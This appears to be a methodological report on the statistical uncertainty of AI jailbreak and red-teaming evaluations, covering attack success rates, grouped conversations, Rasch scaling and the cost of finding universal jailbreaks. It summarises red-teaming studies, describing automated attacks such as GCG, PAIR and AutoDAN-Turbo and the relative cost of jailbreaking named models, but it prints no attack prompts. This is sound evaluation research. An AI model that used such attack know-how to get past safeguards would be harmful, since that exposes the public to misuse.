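Whether to count the choice of prompts as a source of uncertainty depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. One try per prompt measures B's benchmark score exactly but leaves its generalized score uncertain by about 4 points either way. NIST warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is normally the relevant measure for safety, since attackers can write new prompts.

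NIST also tried a more elaborate method, a generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks. This method estimates the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, and separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it relies on extra assumptions about the data, which a tester with 22 questions would have little chance of checking.

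### Paraphrases, repeats and conversations

Many safety tests contain groups of related cases, such as paraphrases of one request or several attacks within one conversation. A model that resists one case in a group will probably resist the others, so the group carries less information than the same number of separate goals. If each group has m cases and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

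design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by this factor. It equals the number of cases when ρ = 0 and the number of groups when ρ = 1.

On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was 3.05 times as large after accounting for this grouping. The test therefore gave about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions (own arithmetic).

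In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect with school mathematics problems made from templates. The standard deviation of the score from one draw to the next was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation between variants was about 0.74, compared with only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository, where grouping did much less harm. Safety paraphrases could be anywhere in this range, but those that differ only in wording are probably closer to the mathematics variants.

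The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from the groups, but this needs a reasonable number of them. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average score per attempt, but coverage was as low as 76% for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries. ASR at k attempts is the same kind of measure as that share, so its intervals may be too narrow even after the correction.

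The rule of three is also less reliable when runs are grouped. In the first round of tests by Jain and colleagues, attackers failed in all 315 runs against Claude Opus 4.6. The rule gives an upper bound of about 1% (3/315) on the attack success rate, but the runs covered only 21 scenarios, 15 times each. The upper bound is about 13% (own arithmetic) for the share of new scenarios in which at least one of 15 first attempts would succeed. Even this bound assumes the 21 scenarios are a random sample.

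### Cisco's conversations

Cisco's results for each model rest on about 466 attacks from about 97 conversations. The 95% margin for a model with an ASR of 12% depends on how closely the results within a conversation are related (own arithmetic):

| Correlation within a conversation | Effective number of attacks | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 466 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.2 | 265 | ±3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 161 | ±5.0 points |
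| 1 | 97 | ±6.5 points |

The margins that Conley and Chang publish correspond to the first row. They acknowledge that these margins may be too small, but they attribute this to the normal approximation and do not mention conversations. Their report does not include the correlation, but anyone with the individual results could easily calculate it.

The choice of row can change a conclusion. Seven of the models had conversation ASRs between 11.16% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 16.20% (Claude Opus 4.6). If all attacks were independent, the interval for the gap between those two would run from 0.6 to 9.4 points, and Opus 4.5 would look significantly safer. If each conversation counts once, the interval runs from −4.6 to 14.7 points, which includes zero (own arithmetic). Even the first interval overstates the evidence for a difference, because these two models have the lowest and highest ASRs of the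 seven.

### Running the attack again

An adaptive attack is partly random, because the attacker model samples its prompts and an early success can influence what it tries next. Some attacks, such as PAIR, start afresh on every goal, so this randomness varies from goal to goal and an interval based on the spread between goals already includes it. Other attacks reuse what they learn on one goal when attacking others. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, builds a library of strategies, so one lucky discovery can raise the ASR on many goals. Resampling the goals from one run does not capture this variation between runs, because every resample benefits from the same discovery.

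Qiu reports a similar case in which all 40 coding tasks came from one repository. Intervals made by resampling whole repositories never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample.

Suppose that an attack's ASR averages 20% and would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points even if each run used unlimited goals. The binomial formula gives one run on 400 goals a standard error of 2.0 points, but including the variation between runs raises it to 5.4. Increasing that run to 1,600 goals would lower the standard error only to 5.1 points. Averaging four separate runs, each on 100 different goals, would lower it to 3.2 points with no more attacks than the original run (own arithmetic, with an invented standard deviation).

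Estimating the variation between runs takes more than two or three runs. With three, a 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 times the observed standard deviation on either side of it. GPT-5's interval of 20% to 57% does not account for variation between runs. AgenticEval's scores are fractions with denominators of 22, 24 and 27, which suggests one run per model. Another run might have produced easier or harder questions.

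Differences in software can change a score as much as chance can. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and was 47% without a system prompt. Part of that range may be due to chance, but a real difference between two laboratories' setups would remain no matter how many prompts they used.

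## What can be concluded from a handful of models?

A test of a handful of models can show that one of them is safer than another, but rarely that one developer's models are safer in general. That would take many more models, and models from the same developer are too similar to count as independent evidence.

### Three claims about safer models

Someone who says that Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's could mean any of three things:

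- A particular Claude model is safer than a particular GPT model.
- The Claude models in the test are safer on average than the GPT models in the test.
- Anthropic's models are safer in general, including those that nobody has tested and those that don't exist yet.

A larger test makes the claims about tested models more certain, because the main things left to chance are the choice of prompts and the attacker's luck. The general claim treats the tested models as a sample of what the developer produces. If each of m models answers its own n prompts, the variance of their average score is

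variance = (V_models + V_test / n) / m

where V_models is the variance in true safety between the developer's models and V_test is the noise from a single prompt. More prompts shrink only the V_test part. If a developer's models differ in true ASR with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the average of four of them has a standard error of at least 3 points, however long the test is.

### The smallest p-value a test can give

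A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce the observed difference between two groups of scores. The tester pools the scores and divides them into groups of the original sizes in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these splits in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

With very few scores, a permutation test can't produce a small p-value. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every score in one group is higher than every score in the other, a two-sided test counts both that split and its mirror image, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

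| Scores in each group | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The number of models also limits how small the p-value can be when comparing rankings. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so even if two tests rank them identically, the two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. With five models, it is 2/120, or 0.017.

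### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) was limited by this floor. It tested whether Google's open-weight Gemma models became safer with each generation, using one model from each: Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion).

The attack was an automated search that proposed prompts, used a small Llama model to judge the answers, and kept the best prompt it found for each combination of harm category and attack style. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these stored prompts that drew a harmful answer. Mitra ran the search three times against each model with different random seeds, and also sent each model 400 plain harmful requests once.

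| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| ASR after the search, mean of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation between runs, in points | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Answers that were not refusals, after the search | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 did worst. Its lowest run, at 32.9%, was above the highest runs for Gemma 2 (30.6%) and Gemma 4 (14.8%). This is the cleanest separation possible with three runs per model, and it gives p = 0.10.

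The first version of the paper reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032. Mitra withdrew them in November 2026, explaining that the program compared decimal numbers too strictly and failed to count re-orderings of the observed split. A reader who knew that three runs a side can't give a p-value below 0.10 could have spotted the error without seeing the code.

A t-test has no such floor, because it assumes the scores follow a bell curve. It gives a p-value of about 0.01 for Gemma 3 against Gemma 4, but 0.14 for Gemma 3 against Gemma 2, whose runs varied widely (own arithmetic). Three runs are too few to check the bell-curve assumption. Mitra recommends at least five runs per model.

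The November revision also changed the success criterion. The first version had counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, even if it was harmless, which made the ASRs two to three times as high. The change made an even larger difference when Mitra replayed the stored attacks on the other generations. Between 14% and 52% of replayed attacks avoided a refusal in the cases the paper describes, but only 1.4% to 7.9% drew a harmful answer from any generation. Gemma 4 was the most resistant, at 1.4% to 2.8%. Since few attacks worked on any generation except the one they were made for, Mitra now considers this result weaker evidence that Gemma 4's improvements are general.

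The repeated runs were most useful for showing how much the results depend on the attacker's luck. On copyright requests, Gemma 4's ASR was 2.8% in two runs and 69.4% in the other, so the reported mean of 25.0% is far from all three. The judge is another weakness. A larger Llama model confirmed 34 of 46 answers that the small Llama judge had labelled harmful, but across all 52 answers checked, the two agreed on harmfulness only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.15).

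The study's own plain requests show Gemma 3's decline, even though Mitra argues that static benchmarks would miss it entirely. Gemma 3's failure rate on these requests was about 6 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points (own arithmetic, treating the requests as independent). One pass through the 400 fixed requests gave clearer statistical evidence of the decline than three search runs of about four hours each, because it produced 400 observations per model rather than three.

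*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that something can happen from claims about language models in general. One well-measured example is enough to support the first kind. If Gemma 3 12B is less safe than Gemma 2 9B, then safety does not always improve from one generation to the next. But the Gemma study can't show why safety fell. Mitra suspects the addition of image input in Gemma 3, but notes that Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best. The models also grew with each generation, so the study can't separate the effects of size and generation.

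### How much tau varies by chance

Agreement between two rankings is also uncertain when there are few models. If the rankings are unrelated and every order is equally likely, Kendall's tau averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))]

for n models. This is about 0.20 for 14 models and 0.15 for 24. Tau therefore has to be about 0.4 with 14 models, or 0.3 with 24, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

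By this standard, several of the correlations between static and dynamic rankings are weak evidence. For the nine Cisco models with two published rates, tau was 0.28, about one standard deviation above zero. Without Amazon's Nova models it rose to 0.73, but with only six models left, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.056 (own arithmetic).

A single pair of models can determine whether a result is significant. On the ten models that SSP-Bench shares with Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, Deniz and colleagues report a tau of 0.511 for HELM's refusal tests (p = 0.047) and 0.467 for their own leaderboard's average (p = 0.073). These two results differ by one of the 45 pairs of models.

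Tau is less certain than the formula implies when some of the models are related. The five Qwen 3.5 models in SSP-Bench scored between 85.2% and 86.6% on the static leaderboard and between 98.6% and 99.1% on the new prompts, so they moved together from the bottom of one ranking to near the top of the other. The published tau of −0.016 comes from 20 models, which form 190 pairs, and 75 of those pairs match a Qwen model with a model from another family (own count). Those 75 pairs provide little more information than comparing a single Qwen model with the other 15 models would.

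Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, address part of this problem. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, and each model appears in 37 of them, so they calculate intervals by resampling models instead of pairs. Resampling whole model families would be safer still for a set like SSP-Bench's, but a handful of families is too few for that to work well.

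### Claude and GPT in Cisco's conversations

Cisco's conversation results contain the largest groups of models from two competing developers. Conley and Chang tested five Claude models and four GPT models:

| Claude model | ASR | GPT model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.18% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 12.97% | GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.61% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13.36% | GPT-5.2 | 23.50% |
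| Haiku 4.5 | 13.53% | GPT-5.4 | 24.68% |
| Opus 4.6 | 16.20% | | |
| **Average** | **13.4%** | **Average** | **18.2%** |

These figures support the three kinds of claim to very different degrees. All calculations here are this report's own, and the intervals cautiously count each conversation as one observation.

| Claim | Difference in ASR | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 is safer than GPT-5.4 | 13.5 points | 95% interval of 2.9 to 24.1 points |
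| These Claude models are safer on average than these GPT models | 4.8 points | 95% interval of −0.1 to 9.7 points |
| Anthropic's models are safer in general | 4.8 points | p = 0.22 |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are the best and worst of the nine models, so choosing them after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the difference. More conversations would narrow the interval for the two averages and probably settle whether these particular groups differ.

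The nine models give little support to the general claim. A permutation test gives a p-value of 0.22, because 28 of the 126 ways to divide the models into groups of five and four produce a gap of at least 4.8 points in either direction. Nine models are enough to produce a low p-value, since a complete separation between the Claude and GPT models would have given one below 0.02. The result is weak because the GPT models differ so much from one another. Mini and Nano had lower rates than four of the five Claude models, and only the two larger GPT models had higher rates than all five.

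The general claim also implies a prediction about each developer's next model. If each developer's models were independent draws from a bell curve, the 95% range for a new model's attack success rate would be about 8% to 19% for Claude and 0% to 42% for GPT. With this much variation within each developer, detecting a true difference of 4.8 points between them would take about 15 independent models from each (own arithmetic), which is more than either company is likely to have on sale at once.

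### Differences within one family

A developer's average also depends on which sizes and settings the tester includes. In SSP-Bench, Gemma 3's safety rate was 93.8% at 1 billion parameters, 91.4% at 4 billion, 84.4% at 12 billion and 85.5% at 27 billion. The old leaderboard had shown a drop of only 1.1 points from the smallest model to the largest. Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the largest model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full. The smallest refused or gave harmless general advice.

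The 8.3-point difference between the smallest and largest models is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, since its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 10 points (own arithmetic). The difference between the 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models could easily be noise. Four models are too few to establish that larger models are generally less safe. Even if safety had fallen with every increase in size, the p-value would have been 0.083, and because safety rose slightly at the last step, it is 0.33 (own arithmetic). Qwen 3.5 shows no such trend between 4 billion and 122 billion parameters.

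Comparing the Gemma 3 scores with those of other families in the same table is risky, because the published failure rates for each kind of harm suggest that the Gemma 3 models answered a different set of prompts. In the privacy category, for example, their rates are consistent with a total of 76 prompts, while those of all the other models are consistent with 246 (own calculation). Taken at face value, the scores make Gemma 4 31B (80.0%) less safe than Gemma 3 12B (84.4%), whereas Mitra found the opposite for the same two models.

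A setting can matter more than the choice of developer. In Cisco's conversations, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had an ASR of 88.30% with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. That 44.8-point drop is about nine times the gap between the Claude and GPT averages. It is strong evidence about this model in these conversations, but counting the two settings as two models would overstate the sample size. Amazon's three Nova models also ranged from 7.89% to 30.85%, so testing only one could have placed Amazon first or well down the list.

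### Why relatives are not independent samples

Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, and sometimes a base model, so they tend to fail on the same items. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, used a public leaderboard of model abilities to estimate how closely two models' scores would rise and fall together if someone redrew the test questions. The median correlation was 0.71 within 12 families of sibling models and 0.50 between models from different providers.

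At a correlation of 0.71, averaging five sibling models instead of testing one reduces the variance due to the choice of questions by only 23%, compared with 80% for five unrelated models (own arithmetic). The correlation may be different for safety tests, and it varied even on the ability tests. In one family of five models derived from Qwen 2.5, the correlation was 0.46 when Yang and Chen resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled one benchmark's questions by subject.

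This correlation is in the test's noise, but models from the same release are probably also alike in their true safety, because a change in a developer's safety training can affect all of them. The five Claude models Cisco tested come from two releases, 4.5 and 4.6, so they may be closer to two observations than to five as evidence about what Anthropic will produce next.

Treating each developer as one independent observation does not fully solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same company, share an architecture or are similar in size. But the highest agreement it highlights was between a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate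 models also had more mistakes in common. Tieman and Markou warn that counting providers or model families reveals little about whether a group of models will fail together.

The public may also see only the best of several siblings. Yang and Chen cite an earlier finding that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release and published the best. Choosing the best score makes a model look better than it is, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that 27 variants all have a true ASR of 10% and a developer scores them on the same 400 prompts. If their scores were independent, the lowest would be about 7% on average. If the scores had a correlation of 0.71, it would be about 8.4% (own arithmetic). Similarity between siblings therefore limits the exaggeration, but it also makes them less informative as a sample.

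Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been before a published lead stopped being significant, for each possible correlation between the variants. The top model on one version of the leaderboard had a statistically significant lead before any correction for hidden attempts. If it had been the best of 27 variants, its lead would have remained significant only with a correlation of at least 0.69 between every pair of variants, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. But of 394 claims that a model was better than the one just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even before that correction.

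### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, such as the mixed model that NIST tried, estimates all these sources of variation together. (The word "model" here means a set of equations, not a language model.) A simple version for safety scores is

log-odds of failure = overall level + family effect + model effect + prompt effect

The analyst assumes that the family effects come from a common distribution and estimates its spread from the data, then does the same for the model and prompt effects. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends this approach for AI evaluations and lists model family as one possible source of variation.

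The main gain is partial pooling. A model with little data of its own borrows information from its relatives, so its estimate moves towards the family average. In a simplified form,

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × family average

w = V_models / (V_models + V_score)

where V_models is the variance between models in the family and V_score is the sampling variance of the model's own score. Suppose a new model fails 4 of 20 prompts, its family averages 10%, and models in the family typically differ from that average by 5 points. The estimate is then 13.6% instead of 20%. If the model had failed 100 of 500 prompts, the estimate would be 19.3%, because its own data would carry nearly all the weight (own arithmetic).

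Partial pooling makes estimates from small samples more stable. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models, which use partial pooling, with three other methods on a test of AI agents and found that the hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. Methods that ignored the grouping could produce spurious differences between AI models.

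Pooling can also hide an unusually unsafe model, the kind a tester most wants to find, because it moves unusual models' estimates towards those of related models. If GPT-5.4 had been tested in only a few conversations, its estimate would have moved towards the much lower rates of Mini and Nano. Reporting the model's own score beside the pooled estimate would show how far the estimate had moved.

No amount of pooling can tell an analyst how much families differ when there are only two or three of them. Even if the tester knew each family's average exactly, the true standard deviation between families could be very different from the observed one (own arithmetic, assuming a bell curve):

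| Families tested | 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they study only a few animal populations. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* advises having at least five groups and warns that with fewer, the estimated variance may collapse to zero, which amounts to assuming that all groups are the same. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, also note that the variance estimate can be imprecise with few groups, and they use simulations with two to eight groups to study the consequences.

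A Bayesian analysis avoids the collapse by starting with a prior, an assumption about how much variation is plausible. But with only two or three families, the answer depends largely on that assumption, so two analysts with different priors could reach different conclusions from the same scores. The 15 models Cisco tested come from five developers, which only just meets the usual minimum. Only one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, is from Google, so the data cannot separate the effect of being a Google model from the peculiarities of that model.

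### Choosing among the tested models

A buyer who is deciding between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 can reasonably ignore the safety of other models from either company, because the buyer will deploy one of these two. This treats the models as fixed effects, which means that each gets its own estimate and they are not assumed to represent a wider population. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* calls this "no pooling" because the groups share no information. The ecology guide says that the choice between fixed and random effects can depend on whether the analyst cares only about the groups in the data or wants to make predictions for new ones.

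This reply is correct, and it makes the buyer's task much easier, because more prompts and runs of the attack will settle the question even with only two models. The developer's average could even mislead the buyer. In Cisco's conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini had a lower ASR than Opus 4.6, although the GPT average was higher.

A buyer comparing many models has to allow for the number of comparisons. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so even if all were equally safe, testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about five false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a single analysis with the models as fixed effects and the questions as random effects. This analysis starts with an overall test for any difference between the models, and it can change which claims about their ranking are supported.

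The buyer's test also has to match what the buyer will use, including settings such as Grok's reasoning mode. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have. If a developer replaces the model behind the same product name during a contract, the buyer must either rerun the test or rely on the developer's general record, for which the evidence is much weaker.

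## How can dynamic results be kept comparable?

An adaptive attack sends each model different prompts, so one model may score worse because it faced stronger ones. Attackers also improve over time, which can make an unchanged model look less safe. Testers can correct for much of this if their tests share something, such as the same attacker, some of the same prompts or an older model tested alongside each model they compare.

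Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) from different attackers can make the more resistant model look worse. Suppose a tester measures an ASR of 10% for a model in January and, with a newer attacker, 15% for its successor in July. If the newer attacker has an ASR of 25% against the January model, the successor is more resistant despite its higher measured ASR. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 had the same weakness.

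Dynamic results depend heavily on the attacker's ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned attacker models so that they wouldn't refuse to attack, then ran four attacks on more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Average success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Testers therefore can't keep results comparable by using the same attacker forever, because it would eventually fail against every new model and the test would saturate.

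Adding a constant to the old scores doesn't work either, because the same upgrade can raise different scores by different amounts. For example, an upgrade that tripled the odds of success would raise an ASR of 5% to 14%, but an ASR of 30% to 56% (own arithmetic).

### What each remedy controls

| Remedy | What it controls | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attacker and budget for every model | The attacker's method and resources | Storing the attacker and its code | The attacker may suit one target better than another |
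| Fixed prompts beside fresh ones | Differences in prompt difficulty | One extra pass per model | The fixed prompts may leak or saturate |
| Replaying each model's attacks on the others | The prompts themselves | Grows with the square of the number of models | The prompts are hardest for the model they came from |
| Repeated independent runs | The attacker's luck | The whole attack, several times over | Every run may share the same bias |
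| Retesting old models with the new attacker | Changes in the attacker over time | At least one extra model per round | Developers may alter or withdraw the old models |

Using the same attacker means using the same code as well as the same method. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for robustness research, reports that correcting an error in how the software splits text into tokens significantly raised the success rate of a standard attack on Llama 2 7B. The attacker model also has to remain available. A tester can store a copy of an open-weight model, but a company may retire a commercial one.

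Replaying attacks across a large group of models takes many calls. If one attack is written against each of ten models for each of 200 goals, sending every attack to the other nine models takes 18,000 calls. Replaying is also biased against the model the attacker originally faced, as the replays by Jain and colleagues and by Mitra showed. It is fairer to compare two models using only attacks written against other models.

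*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, proposes an index of how concentrated an attack's success is among the models tested. The index is calculated by squaring each model's share of the attack's total success and adding the squares. For four models, it would range from 0.25 for an attack that works equally well on all of them to 1 for an attack that works on only one. Attacks with an index near 1 are poor choices for a test shared across models.

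Retesting an old model only helps if it hasn't changed. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend following a panel of fixed model versions over time. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues suggest detecting unannounced changes to a commercial model by comparing its current answers with stored answers to the same prompts (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026). Even an unchanged model's answers vary, so they first measure by how much.

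### Putting different prompts on one scale

Shared prompts can also show how hard each model's own prompts were. The usual method comes from educational testing, where candidates often sit different versions of an exam. Georg Rasch's 1960 model gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty β. The chance of passing depends only on the difference:

Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model passes a safety test item by giving an acceptable answer. Its chance of passing is 50% if its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit (called a logit) higher, and 88% if it is two logits higher.

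Suppose three models each answer 100 shared items, all with difficulty 0, and then face fresh items from an adaptive attacker. Model R takes the test a year later, when the attacker has improved. The scores are invented, and the last two columns are calculated with the formula.

| Model | Shared items passed | Own fresh items passed | Ability | Difficulty of fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
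| Q | 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R | 88% | 60% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

P and Q have the same score on their fresh items, but P's items were one logit harder. The Rasch model predicts that Q would pass 27% of the items written for P. R's 60% is better than it looks because its items were the hardest.

All the evidence about the gap between P and Q comes from the shared items. A low score on an item that only one model has answered could mean that the item is hard or that the model is weak, so adding fresh items doesn't help the comparison unless other models answer them too. With 100 shared items, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 logits (own arithmetic).

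### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses a panel of nine open-weight models to keep dynamic results comparable. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, has separate scales for refusing harmful requests, over-refusal, following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with a user's mistakes.

The first scale began with 500 candidate items, made by combining harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques. Each panel model answered each item 40 times. The 293 items that at least one panel model passed between 20% and 80% of the time became the anchor set. Fitting the Rasch model to these items gave estimates of their difficulties, which stay fixed when a new model takes the test.

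The new model first answers anchor items with difficulties close to its estimated ability. If that estimate falls outside the panel's range, a search generates about 50 new items that the model passes roughly half the time. These items give the most information about where the model belongs on the scale, whereas an ordinary attack looks for prompts the model fails as often as possible. The panel then answers the new items to place their difficulties on the existing scale.

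To check stability, Wang, Yu and Zhang refitted the scale nine times, leaving out one panel model each time. On harmful requests, the order of item difficulties hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.992), and no model's ability moved by more than 0.034 logits. Individual item difficulties were less stable. Their median shift across the four scales was 2.5 to 3.6 times what sampling noise would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right, so the choice of panel has some effect.

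Placing new models was harder. Three of five models from families outside the panel were above the panel's range on harmful requests. One of them, Falcon-H1R, has only 7 billion parameters, and its estimated ability was 4.91 on the short adaptive test and 3.60 on the full anchor set. With the new items added, the estimates became 3.12 and 3.28. The reported standard errors for these two are below 0.05, but they understate the uncertainty because they were calculated as if the item difficulties were known.

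Leading commercial models may well be beyond the panel's range too. If a model's ability were 6 logits, the search would produce items of about that difficulty. The strongest panel model, at 1.05 logits, would pass such an item less than 1% of the time and would most likely fail all 40 attempts (own arithmetic). The panel's results would then show only that the item was very hard, and measuring its difficulty would require stronger reference models.

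The Rasch model also assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption with up to 192 models on eight static safety benchmarks, and it failed on all eight. Within each benchmark, item sharpness varied by roughly a factor of ten. But sharpness is hard to estimate, even with that many models. When they fitted one benchmark separately to two halves of the models, without a statistical correction for small samples, the 25 sharpest items in one half kept only 28% of their sharpness in the other. With nine models, a simple Rasch scale is a reasonable compromise if readers treat small gaps with caution.

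A bigger problem for adaptive testing is that a model may have weaknesses that other models don't share. The search found items that a small DeepSeek model passed about half the time, although the shared scale predicted an average pass rate of 83%. These items may have exploited weaknesses that the rest of the panel didn't have. A single difficulty per item can't represent such weaknesses, which are what an adaptive attacker looks for.

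Wang, Yu and Zhang acknowledge two further limits. Language models write and judge many of the items, and repeating trials reduces noise but not systematic bias. The search can combine only the requests, techniques and conversation scripts that the researchers collected, so it may miss other weaknesses.

### Measuring effort

When an attacker can break every model, evaluators can no longer use the attack success rate (ASR) to tell the models apart, but they can still compare how much effort each one takes to break. The testing company PRISM Eval reported in *LLM Robustness Leaderboard v1* (2025) that its automated attacker had an ASR of 100% on 37 of 41 models, yet the average number of attempts needed varied more than 300-fold between models.

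The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures attack effort in expert time. The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, and found one in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The testers used a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the first model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second.

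That roughly 40-fold difference comes from only one search per model, and it depends partly on the experts' luck, what they already knew and what other people had published. The institute says its report is meant to show broad trends rather than compare particular models.

### Attacks that never succeed

Measures of attacker effort need a rule for attacks that haven't succeeded when the budget runs out. Suppose the limit is 50 attempts per goal. Against model A, the attacker achieves 90 of 100 goals, after 10 attempts on average. Against model B, it achieves 10, after 2 attempts on average. Averaging over the successes alone makes B look easier to break. Counting each failure as 50 attempts gives averages of 14 for A and about 45 for B. The figure for B is a minimum, because nobody knows how many more attempts the 90 failed goals would have taken.

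*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, handles this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The estimated share of goals still unachieved after s attempts is

(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₛ/nₛ)

where nₖ is the number of attacks still running at attempt k and dₖ is the number that first succeed then. The study counts strategies tried rather than single prompts, but the calculation is the same.

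The Kaplan–Meier method is most useful when some attacks stop early. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed within ten attempts, a technical fault then stops 30 others, and 10 of the remaining 50 succeed by the twentieth attempt. A simple count gives an ASR of 30%, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. This estimate assumes that the 30 interrupted attacks would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 50. If the attacker model had instead stopped pursuing the hardest goals, 36% would probably be too high.

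### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured effort in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team built 1,500 attacks from 67 mostly public techniques. A program generated 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To save money, the team tried each attack on a few requests first and ran only the promising attacks on the full set.

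| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

This is a static test with an effort score. Every model faced the same pool of prompts, so the team didn't need to link results from different prompts. They left out adaptive attacks because these would take too many resources at this scale, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard therefore gives little evidence of how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would compare under adaptive attack.

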